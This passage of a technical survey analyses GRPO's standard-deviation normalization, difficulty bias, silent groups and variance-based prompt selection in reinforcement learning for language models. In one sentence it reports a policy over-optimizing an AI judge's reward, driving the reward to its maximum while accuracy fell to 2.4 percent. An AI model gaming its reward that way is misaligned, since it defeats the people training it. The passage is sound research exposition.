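Training can also still stall at mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, with an automatic checker scoring the responses. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed with one that gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the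 all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial success rates aren't enough to tell which reward is better.

Low-variance prompts can also be less useful under GRPO because their score differences are less reliable. In agent tasks with automatic rewards, Wang and colleagues dropped the prompts with the least variance before each update. This raised GRPO's peak success rate by 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points on three of four tasks and lowered it by 3.0 points on the fourth. With Dr. GRPO, which does not enlarge small score differences as GRPO does, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points.

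Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can do harm when the rewards come from a learned model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

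## What dividing by the standard deviation does to each prompt's weight

GRPO's squared advantages sum to G in every group whose rewards aren't all equal, so prompts A and B have about equal weight. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the sum would be Gσ², which is 5 for A and 0.001 for B.

The update also depends on the gradients ∇ log π of the individual responses. Along any one direction in parameter space, the update from centred scores equals

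σ × (correlation between score and gradient) × (standard deviation of the gradient),

with all three computed over the group. Dividing by σ removes the first factor. What remains is how consistently higher scores go with a particular change in the parameters, however small the differences between those scores are.

### The exact update with right-or-wrong rewards

If a checker marks k of G responses correct, the group mean is k/G and

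σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

Each correct response has a centred score of (G − k)/G and each incorrect one has −k/G. Let s₊ be the mean of ∇ log π over the correct responses and s₋ the mean over the incorrect ones. Averaging advantage times gradient over the group gives

(1/G) × [k × (G − k)/G × s₊ − (G − k) × k/G × s₋] = k(G − k)/G² × (s₊ − s₋) = σ²(s₊ − s₋).

GRPO divides this by σ, so its update is σ(s₊ − s₋). Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for the first update on freshly sampled responses, leaving aside the KL penalty. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already derived the same formulas in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

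For groups of eight, the identity gives these values:

| Correct responses | Largest single advantage in GRPO | Multiplier in GRPO (σ) | Multiplier without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.29 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the multiplier on the whole update for a group split 7–1 from 44 to 66 percent of the multiplier for a group split 4–4. The multiplier is still highest for an even split. *What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as putting the most force on prompts that are almost decided, such as a 7–1 group, and very little on contested ones. That is true of the largest single advantage, but not of the multiplier on the whole update.

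Responses also differ in ways unrelated to correctness, and these differences add random noise to the update. Because the squared advantages always sum to G, the amount of noise in GRPO's update is about the same whatever the split between correct and incorrect responses. A 7–1 group therefore contributes a weaker signal than a 4–4 group but about as much noise. Without the division, its signal and noise both shrink.

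With a reward model, the identity still holds if the difference s₊ − s₋ is replaced by the slope of a straight line fitted to the gradients as a function of the scores. Dividing every score in a group by 71 divides σ by 71 but makes the slope 71 times as steep, so the GRPO update stays the same. A small σ therefore means a small multiplier only when the rewards have a fixed unit, as rewards of 0 and 1 do.

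### The objective that GRPO maximizes

In a very large group, k/G approaches the success rate p. The update without division then approaches ∇p, and GRPO's approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

so GRPO's update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Thus GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while the version without division maximizes the average success rate. Statisticians have long used this arcsine transformation because it gives an estimated proportion nearly the same sampling variance whatever the true proportion is.

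Raising a prompt's success rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.192 to the arcsine objective, and raising it from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.100. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the two gains count equally. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the difference matters mainly if training stops before then or if progress on some prompts hinders progress on others.

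*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* named this reweighting the question-level difficulty bias. A given improvement in the success rate has a weight of 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. The extra weight goes to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones, which is hard to justify if the aim is to help with hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's advantages by one minus the group's success rate makes the weight one-sided. It is then 4.4 at p = 0.05 and 0.23 at p = 0.95, and the objective becomes

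arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)).

The second term is largest at p = 0.5. They interpret it as a regularizer that keeps some probability on wrong answers, so the policy continues to explore other solutions.

Whether GRPO favours hard prompts depends on the objective it is compared with. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, conclude that training with right-or-wrong rewards, including GRPO, is biased towards easier questions. They start from the logarithm of the success rate p, whose gradient is ∇p/p. Relative to that gradient, training without dividing by the standard deviation weights each prompt by p, and GRPO weights it by √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.23 at p = 0.05 and 4.4 at p = 0.95. This is consistent with the difficulty bias, because GRPO gives hard prompts more weight than average accuracy would and less than average log-accuracy would.

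Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They took the size of a prompt's GRPO update to be √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. Problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent accounted for 13.9 percent of the total update size without the division and 24.7 percent with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40 and 60 percent fell from 22.8 to 17.5 percent. These calculations assume that s₊ − s₋ has the same length for every problem, which may not be true in a real network.

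They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter that sets its success rate. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start averaged a success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. At the same learning rate, though, GRPO's steps are at least twice as large because 1/σ is never below 2, so some of its lead may reflect faster training. The simulated prompts also share no parameters, so extra training on one can't harm performance on another.

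### Small groups lose most of the extra weight

The arcsine objective describes very large groups. In a small group, σ is on average below √(p(1 − p)), partly because many groups for a very hard or very easy prompt contain no mixture of right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of size G produces on average a fraction of about

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

of the large-group gradient. To reach a fraction of 1 − ε, G must be about 1/(8εp(1 − p)). This approximation is too optimistic for small groups at extreme success rates, so the table gives their exact results.

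| Success rate | G for 90% of the large-group gradient | G for 95% | G for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

With the common group size of eight, a prompt at p = 0.5 gets 93 percent of the gradient it would get in a very large group, and a prompt at p = 0.05 gets 54 percent. Small groups therefore weaken the difficulty bias. Without the division, the expected update at p = 0.05 is 19 percent as large as at p = 0.5, whatever the group size. The division raises this to 25 percent in groups of eight and 44 percent in very large groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used groups of eight, the division raised extreme prompts' share of the update only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

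Increasing G to reduce noise therefore also changes GRPO's objective by moving weight towards extreme prompts. Without the division, a larger G increases every prompt's expected update by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same.

The law doesn't carry over to reward-model scores in this form. If the scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution and the expected gradient changes linearly with the score, a group of eight produces about 90 percent of the large-group gradient on every prompt, regardless of its true σ. But the σ estimated from a sampled group is noisy, so two prompts with the same true σ can get quite different weights by chance.

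### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyse another effect of small groups, mainly for advantages that are centred but not divided by the standard deviation. They compare a response's advantage, r − k/G, with r − p, the advantage it would get if the policy's true success rate, p, were known. Over all groups, k/G equals p on average, so the average error is zero. But they consider only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response, since the others produce no update.

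For a hard prompt, keeping only mixed groups removes many groups with no correct answers and hardly any with only correct ones. In the groups that remain, k/G overestimates p on average, so the advantages are too low. For an easy prompt, k/G underestimates p on average, so the advantages are too high. At p = 0.5, the two kinds of group are equally likely to be removed, and the average error is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that when p is below 1/G or above (G − 1)/G, the error has the same sign in every mixed group, because k/G always lies between those two values.

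With p = 0.05 and groups of eight, k/G averages 0.149 in mixed groups. A correct response gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, and an incorrect one gets −0.145 instead of −0.05. The reduction for correct responses is almost exactly the factor (G − 1)/G that separates centring from RLOO, so a higher learning rate makes up for it. The penalty for incorrect responses is almost three times too large, but this compensates for the all-wrong groups, where incorrect responses get no penalty. Over all groups, the expected update from centred scores is still proportional to the true gradient, so the bias in individual advantages within mixed groups doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

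Dividing by σ doesn't remove the conditional error. At p = 0.05, a correct response would get an advantage of 4.36 if p were known, but in a group of eight it gets at most 2.65.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW, which keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. On prompts with a success rate below this estimate, it increases the advantages of correct responses and reduces the penalties on incorrect ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse. They tested it with GRPO and two related methods on three language models, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and the score on the hardest problems of one benchmark rose by 3.4 points. These gains suggest that rare correct answers deserve more weight. They are weaker evidence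 that correcting the bias caused the improvement, because the same multipliers could help even if the original advantages were unbiased.

The analysis also covers continuous rewards between 0 and 1. A conditional error appears if the trainer updates only on groups whose scores differ by more than some threshold and this selection shifts the expected group mean. With a reward model, nearly all groups contribute to the update, so this error arises only if developers filter out groups with a low spread.

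### The case for dividing

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends dividing by the standard deviation σ as a way of choosing the step size. A gradient step works well only if the slope doesn't change much during the step, so optimizers should take smaller steps where the objective is more curved. For a simple policy and prompts with one correct response each, the paper proves that the curvature of the success rate is at most proportional to the reward variance p(1 − p). A low variance therefore allows a larger step. But the variance can rise during the step, and allowing for this gives a curvature bound proportional to σ, which supports steps proportional to 1/σ.

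Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the version without division if the average σ is below 0.4. The proof also assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. The paper's measurements of interference in a real run show that the gradients of different prompts were almost perpendicular at the start but became more aligned during training.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of eight, using three random seeds and a learning rate chosen to suit the version without division. These are the final accuracies:

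| Evaluation | Group standard deviation | Batch standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier grade-school problems | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Harder grade-school problems | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |

All three versions performed alike for the first 100 steps. On the harder problems, the lead over the version without division then grew to about 7 points by step 300 before narrowing. The condition on the average σ already held in the early phase, but the prompts that produced updates in that phase had similar success rates, so the division hardly changed their relative weights.

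In a single run on hard problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored about 6 points higher on a held-out benchmark than the version without division. On a set where the model could already solve 68 percent of the problems, the three versions ended at 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 percent, which is within the variation between seeds. Small differences are unsurprising, because σ varies little between mixed groups of eight.

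The paper also shows how to keep the larger steps without changing the objective. Its variant IS-GRPO selects prompts with probability proportional to σ and then divides by σ. The two factors cancel, so the average update follows the gradient of the plain success rate. On the largely solved set, IS-GRPO reached 87.1 percent, about one percentage point above the others.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model, and the paper leaves RLHF as an open question, but part of the argument should carry over. If one prompt's scores are ten times as large as another's for no good reason, its gradient and curvature are also ten times as large, and dividing by σ corrects the step. The division's insensitivity to scale is most useful in this case, because a batch standard deviation can't correct for scales that differ between prompts.

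### When the size of the differences matters

The objections come from tasks in which the policy must learn from the size of reward differences. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event. They rewarded each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

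They first used a minimal policy that chose among 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories. GRPO trained it to choose the lowest available probability in categories where the true probability was below 0.5, and the highest where it was above 0.5. They then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

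| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The accuracy of yes-or-no answers hardly differed, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the responses in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.8. The 0.8 prediction scores 0.13 higher than the 0.7 prediction if the event happens and 0.41 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.028 lower, so centring alone correctly favours 0.7. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns both gaps into advantages of 1 and −1. The 0.8 prediction then gets +1 in 70 percent of groups and −1 in 30 percent, for an average of +0.4, so the policy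 becomes overconfident.

This mechanism requires that the same response can get different rewards on different occasions, and that the whole group shares the outcome. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, so ordinary RLHF doesn't have this problem. It could appear if each group's rewards came from the reactions of one randomly chosen user.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in models trained to decline questions. The prompt states a target accuracy t. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. But if four responses in a group are wrong and four decline, GRPO gives the wrong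 answers an advantage of −1 and the refusals an advantage of 1 at either target. The advantages depend on the size of the penalty only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and these groups were rare.

An earlier attempt with GRPO had produced a model that did not respond to the target. He and his colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost the same at every target.

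Removing the division alone allowed prompts with high targets to dominate the update, and the share of declined questions fluctuated sharply during training. Multiplying all rewards by 1 − t from the start limited the penalties, but the model again failed to distinguish the targets. The successful version introduced this scaling gradually.

With a reward model and more than two responses per group, GRPO usually preserves the relative spacing of the scores, so it loses less information than in these two-valued groups. It still discards the overall size of the differences on each prompt, which can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a habit, such as ending with a joke, raises the score by 0.1 on seven prompts in ten and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The habit lowers the score by 0.23 on average. But if half the responses in each group have the habit and nothing else affects their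 scores, GRPO gives responses with the habit an average advantage of +0.4 and reinforces it. The reversal disappears if other differences between the responses affect the scores much more than the habit does, because σ is then about the same on every prompt.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.1 has a 52.5 percent chance of being preferred, and one that trails by 1 has a 27 percent chance. Over the ten prompts, judges would prefer the response with the joke only 45 percent of the time, so GRPO would be training the policy against their preferences. This assumes a 1-point gap means the same on every prompt. If the reward model's score differences are exaggerated on those three prompts, the joking habit may be an improvement, and dividing by σ would be the better choice.

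## Groups with equal scores, and where to spend samples

A group whose scores are all equal adds nothing to the update except any KL penalty in the loss, because dividing by σ can enlarge a small score difference but can't create one. In some runs with a right-or-wrong checker, about half of all groups have equal scores. A learned reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so its uninformative groups are harder to find.

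### How often a checker's groups are silent

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The G responses are independent, so all of them are correct with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95⁸, or 0.66, so about 66 percent of this prompt's groups have equal scores.

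| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Increasing the group size quickly makes groups with equal scores rare when the success rate is moderate, but not when it is close to 0 or 1. At a success rate of p = 0.01, a group needs about 230 responses to have a 90 percent chance of including both successes and failures.

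Groups with equal scores waste computing time, but they don't bias the update from centred scores. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proves that the squared centred rewards in a group add up on average to (G − 1)p(1 − p), including groups with equal scores. At p = 0.05 and G = 8 this average is 0.33, because the sum is zero in two thirds of the groups and about 1 in the rest. The update is noisier because fewer groups contribute to it and each contributes more.

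Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how often groups were silent while training Qwen3-1.7B on about 38,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34 percent of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17 percent. During training, 62 percent of groups were silent with four responses per problem, 48 percent with eight, 37 percent with 16 and 31 percent with 32. The average success rate was 39 percent. If every problem had that rate, only 2 percent of groups of eight would be silent, so nearly all the silent groups came from problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

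The rate often rises during training. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight in which the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent. Accuracy on Olympiad problems peaked at 46.3 percent and then fell to 43.0. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), the silent rate on another set of mathematics problems rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. But Koyluoglu's rate, with eight responses per group, stayed near 48 percent for 1,000 steps. A high rate is ambiguous because it includes both problems that the policy has mastered and problems that it can't yet solve.

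### Discarding silent groups and refilling the batch

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to avoid training on groups whose responses all get the same reward. The trainer generates groups for more prompts than it needs, drops the groups with equal rewards, and continues until the remaining groups fill a batch. If a share s of groups is dropped, this takes 1/(1 − s) times as many responses on average, or twice as many at s = 0.5.

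Refilling the batch with mixed groups doesn't change the direction of the average update. Groups with equal scores contribute zero, so if they make up a fraction s of all groups, the average over mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by 1 − s. Refilling makes the update larger, and also less noisy because the batch contains more mixed groups. Plain GRPO with a batch 1/(1 − s) times as large and a suitable learning rate should therefore learn about as much from the same number of responses.

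Koyluoglu's runs allow a rough test of this argument. With batches of eight problems and eight responses to each, DAPO dropped half of its groups, generated 137 responses per step, and reached 42.5 percent accuracy on held-out problems. Plain GRPO with 16 problems, and thus 128 responses per step, reached 41.4 percent. Each figure is an average of two runs, and Koyluoglu's reported standard errors imply an error of about 0.8 points for a single comparison, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be noise.

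Counting responses can overstate how much time DAPO takes, because generation is only part of a training step. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 processors. DAPO generated three times as many responses per step as GRPO, but its steps took only 1.83 times as long.

Neither refilling nor larger groups help much with problems that the policy never solves. In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 hard mathematics problems. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 54.8 percent with six responses per problem, 54.7 percent with twelve, and 51.6 percent with DAPO.

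Lu and colleagues did better by changing the prompts. For problems that the policy solved at most once in six attempts, they searched for extra instructions that led to more correct answers. The policy answered with these instructions in the prompt, and the update then made the successful answers more likely when the instructions were absent. This raised average accuracy to 63.0 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for plain GRPO with eight responses per problem. Both methods needed about the same number of responses, including those used in the search.

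### Scores that never tie and scores that saturate

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so DAPO's filter would keep nearly every group, even one like prompt B's, whose scores differ by hundredths of a point.

In an extreme case from *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot-control models, a random term in the reward almost always made the scores in a group differ. As a result, groups whose attempts all had the same outcome usually passed the filter.

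A filter for reward-model scores therefore needs a threshold above zero, in a unit that makes score differences meaningful. For example, a developer might drop groups in which the higher-scored response in an average pair has less than a 55 percent chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to an average score gap of 0.2, or a σ of about 0.18 if scores are normally distributed. How well this threshold works depends on how well the reward model is calibrated.

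Scores from an AI judge with a rubric do tie, because they often take only a few values and have a maximum. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics, while a smaller fixed model judged the answers. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5 percent had equal scores. In 95.5 percent of those groups, every response scored 0.8 or more, so the usual cause was a rubric that all the responses satisfied. During training, the average σ over all groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064, but the share of groups with equal scores didn't rise, so scores were also getting closer together in the other groups.

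Chen and colleagues also examined an earlier design that alternated between training the answers and the rubrics on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, its silent rate stayed between 27 and 32 percent up to step 800 and was 44 percent at step 1,000.

Equal scores can mean that the responses are nearly the same, or that the rubric misses real differences between them. RACE, a method by Chen and colleagues, separates these cases by comparing the wording and meaning of the responses. It leaves both kinds of group out of the policy update and uses the rubric failures to train the rubric writer. It also drops groups whose scores are nearly equal, initially those with a σ of at most 0.03 or with near-ties in at least 70 percent of pairs. It then adjusts these thresholds to keep the share of dropped groups near 20 percent.

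The policy averaged 73.0 percent over eight benchmarks with this filter and 70.8 percent without it. Dropping groups with nearly equal scores might explain the gain, since groups with exactly equal scores carry no reward signal anyway. However, it is unclear how many nearly equal groups the method dropped, because exactly equal groups alone exceeded the 20 percent target, which would push the threshold for σ towards zero.

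### Adding differences to silent groups

A finer reward can separate responses that a checker treats alike. Tan and colleagues used an AI judge to grade the reasoning in correct responses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and compared these grades only among correct responses to the same problem. The share of responses with zero advantage then stayed at about 44 percent instead of rising to 69, and peak accuracy on the Olympiad problems rose from 46.3 to 51.3 percent. (A reward model can also rank a whole group at once, as in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026).)

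The added differences have to be informative. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's grades with random ones, accuracy was lower than with plain GRPO. When they rewarded length among correct responses, accuracy reached 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent. Using the judge's grades as the only reward led to over-optimization, and the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell to 2.4 percent.

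Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied all-correct groups. They trained Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts, then averaged the results over eight benchmarks. One remedy added k fictitious rewards of 0 to each all-correct group before calculating the advantages. The mean becomes G/(G + k) and the standard deviation √(Gk)/(G + k), so each correct response gets an advantage of

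[1 − G/(G + k)] / [√(Gk)/(G + k)] = √(k/G).

(Yang and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller values.) On the 4-billion-parameter model, every version did worse than plain GRPO:

| Zeros added to each group | Advantage of each correct response | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 35.9 |
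| 8 | 1.00 | 32.4 |

The untrained model scored 35.8, so some versions made it worse. Yang and colleagues explain that the larger advantages contain no information about which responses are better. The fictitious failures have no text, so they contribute no gradient, while every real response gets the same push towards higher probability. If nearly all the policy's responses are correct, these pushes almost cancel on average, as they did with prompt B's raw scores. What remains is mostly sampling noise, and adding more fictitious failures mostly amplifies that noise.

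The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did improve with three zeros, from 28.9 to 30.7, so the harm isn't universal.

Yang and colleagues got better results with real wrong answers. They prompted the policy to write incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. The average score rose from 28.9 to 31.5 on the smaller model and from 38.7 to 41.2 on the larger one. On Llama-3.1-8B the gain was only 0.7 points.

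The scores depended a good deal on how the wrong answers were produced. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution lowered them to 27.7 and 33.4. Because all the tokens in a response share its advantage, this version also penalized the correct reasoning before the false answer.

Yang and colleagues also added a reward model's score to the checker's reward. This raised the averages to 29.6 and 40.2, a smaller increase than the written failures produced.

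### Why variance guides the choice of prompts

The methods above try to use groups with equal scores. Another approach is to generate fewer of these groups by sampling responses to prompts where the rewards are likely to vary.

For 0/1 rewards, the case for this is that GRPO's update equals σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. If no response's gradient is longer than M, the update can't be longer than 2Mσ. This limit is highest when half the responses are correct, so prompts with success rates near 0.5 allow the largest updates. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) prove the same limit for rewards of 1 and −1, where it is Mσ because σ is twice as large.

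Sampling more responses to a prompt also makes its contribution to the update less noisy. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the variance of a prompt's gradient estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n responses, even with GRPO's normalization. If v is a prompt's noise variance with a single response and the total number of responses is fixed, the sum of v/n over all prompts is smallest when n is proportional to √v.

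*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to RLOO, whose noise on a prompt with n responses is proportional to the reward variance divided by n − 1. Suppose two prompts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.05, and the trainer can sample 16 responses in total. If their gradients are otherwise equally noisy, the best split is about 11 responses for the first prompt and 5 for the second. Splitting responses this way reduces noise without changing RLOO's objective, because a prompt's expected update doesn't depend on n.

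One criterion in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) maximizes the lowest reward variance in the batch, rather than favouring the prompts with the highest variance. This can allocate extra responses to prompts that would otherwise give no learning signal because their responses all score the same.

### How recent methods find the right prompts

A prompt's variance isn't known in advance and changes as the policy learns, so Kim and colleagues estimate it from trial responses. In their runs with 64 responses per prompt, the policy first answers 384 prompts 16 times each. The trainer keeps prompts with a success rate between 0.125 and 0.75, and the policy answers 128 of them another 48 times. That makes 12,288 responses per step, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO.

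With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as this method to reach the target accuracy. DAPO did not always reach the target, and when it did, it needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many. With 16 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the reported counts and step times imply that this method took roughly 15 hours of training to reach the target, compared with 34 for GRPO and 25 for DAPO.

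Jiang and colleagues sample responses in rounds. Every prompt in the batch starts with a few, and in each later round only the prompts with the highest reward variance so far get more. This took up to 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO to reach the same accuracy on mathematics, and 1.49 times fewer on code. But with only four responses in the first round, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 will get all wrong answers, and so zero reward variance, 81 percent of the time. Such a prompt will often be dropped before the policy produces a correct answer.

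Koyluoglu's method predicts the variance before generating anything. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and keeps a running estimate of σ for each bin. To choose a problem, it draws a random value around each bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. Bins that it hasn't used for a while become more uncertain, so it tries them again from time to time. These are the results with eight problems and eight responses per problem kept for training at each step:

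| Choice of problems | Accuracy | Responses generated per step | Silent groups in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40.2% | 64 | 46% |
| Drop problems solved 0 or 8 times before training | 41.2% | 64 | 18% |
| Fixed weights for the bins | 41.6% | 64 | 19% |
| Koyluoglu's method | 42.3% | 64 | 11% |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 137 | 0% |

Koyluoglu's method scored higher than uniform sampling in seven of ten combinations of batch and group size, and its average lead across all ten was 0.64 points. Its best result was 42.9 percent, against 41.6 for uniform sampling. Each comparison has an error of about 0.8 points, so the evidence that selection beats uniform sampling is stronger than the evidence about which selection method is best.

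A low share of silent groups is a poor goal in itself, because the share that the method removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy. With four problems and 32 responses each, the method removed 96 percent of silent groups and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. With 32 problems and four responses each, it removed 57 percent and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The gain was larger when each step covered a wider range of difficulty (a correlation of 0.88), but forcing a wider range within one setting helped much less than expected from this correlation.

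### What carries over to reward models

Most of this evidence comes from work that scores answers with checkers rather than learned reward models. Kim and colleagues say the most immediate open problem is extending their work to continuous or noisy rewards, including those from learned reward models.

A few methods handle continuous scores. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to predict each prompt's reward variance. Its method beat uniform selection on a number puzzle with continuous rewards for intermediate steps. Koyluoglu's method, used to train a research agent with graded rewards, matched the final score of uniform sampling with 45 percent as many responses. Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences.

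The link between variance and the size of the update doesn't hold for GRPO with reward-model scores. With any reward, the update can't be longer than M times the average absolute advantage. Under GRPO, that average is 0.89 for prompt A's group and 0.95 for prompt B's, so the limit is slightly higher for B, although A's variance is 5,000 times as large. With centring alone, the averages are 1.0 and 0.015, so variance matters much more. Even then, variance sets only an upper limit, and the update stays small if the high-scoring and low-scoring responses have similar gradients.

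High variance can also come from the scale of the scores. If a reward model exaggerates all its score differences on one prompt tenfold, the square-root rule needlessly assigns that prompt ten times as many responses. A single extreme score has a similar effect. If A's best response scored 20 instead of 2, the rule would assign A almost eight times as many responses.

Noise causes the same problem. If one prompt has a quality variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.9, and another has 0.4 and 0.1, a rule based on total variance ranks the first higher even though there is less to learn from it.

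Small trial groups also introduce errors. Suppose all prompts have the same true variance and normally distributed scores, and the trainer samples four responses to each prompt and keeps the quarter of prompts with the highest sample variance. This selection is random, but the selected prompts will appear to have about twice their true variance.

Choosing prompts by variance also changes which problems the policy trains on. Problems that the untrained model never solved made up 34 percent of Koyluoglu's pool but almost none of the problems that the method selected in the comparison above. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not learn to solve more of the test problems. Averaged over the ten settings, it solved 15.1 percent of them in all 16 attempts, against 14.2 percent with uniform sampling, and 75.0 percent at least once, against 75.5 percent.

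In RLHF, the neglected prompts could include ones where the policy already behaves well, such as dangerous requests that it consistently declines. Their scores would vary little, so training would rarely revisit them, and training on other prompts could weaken the behaviour unnoticed. Kim and colleagues found that 81 percent of the problems that a policy fully solved in one pass through the data were still fully solved in the next. They took this as grounds for removing such problems, but it also means that the policy failed at least once on about a fifth of them in that next pass.

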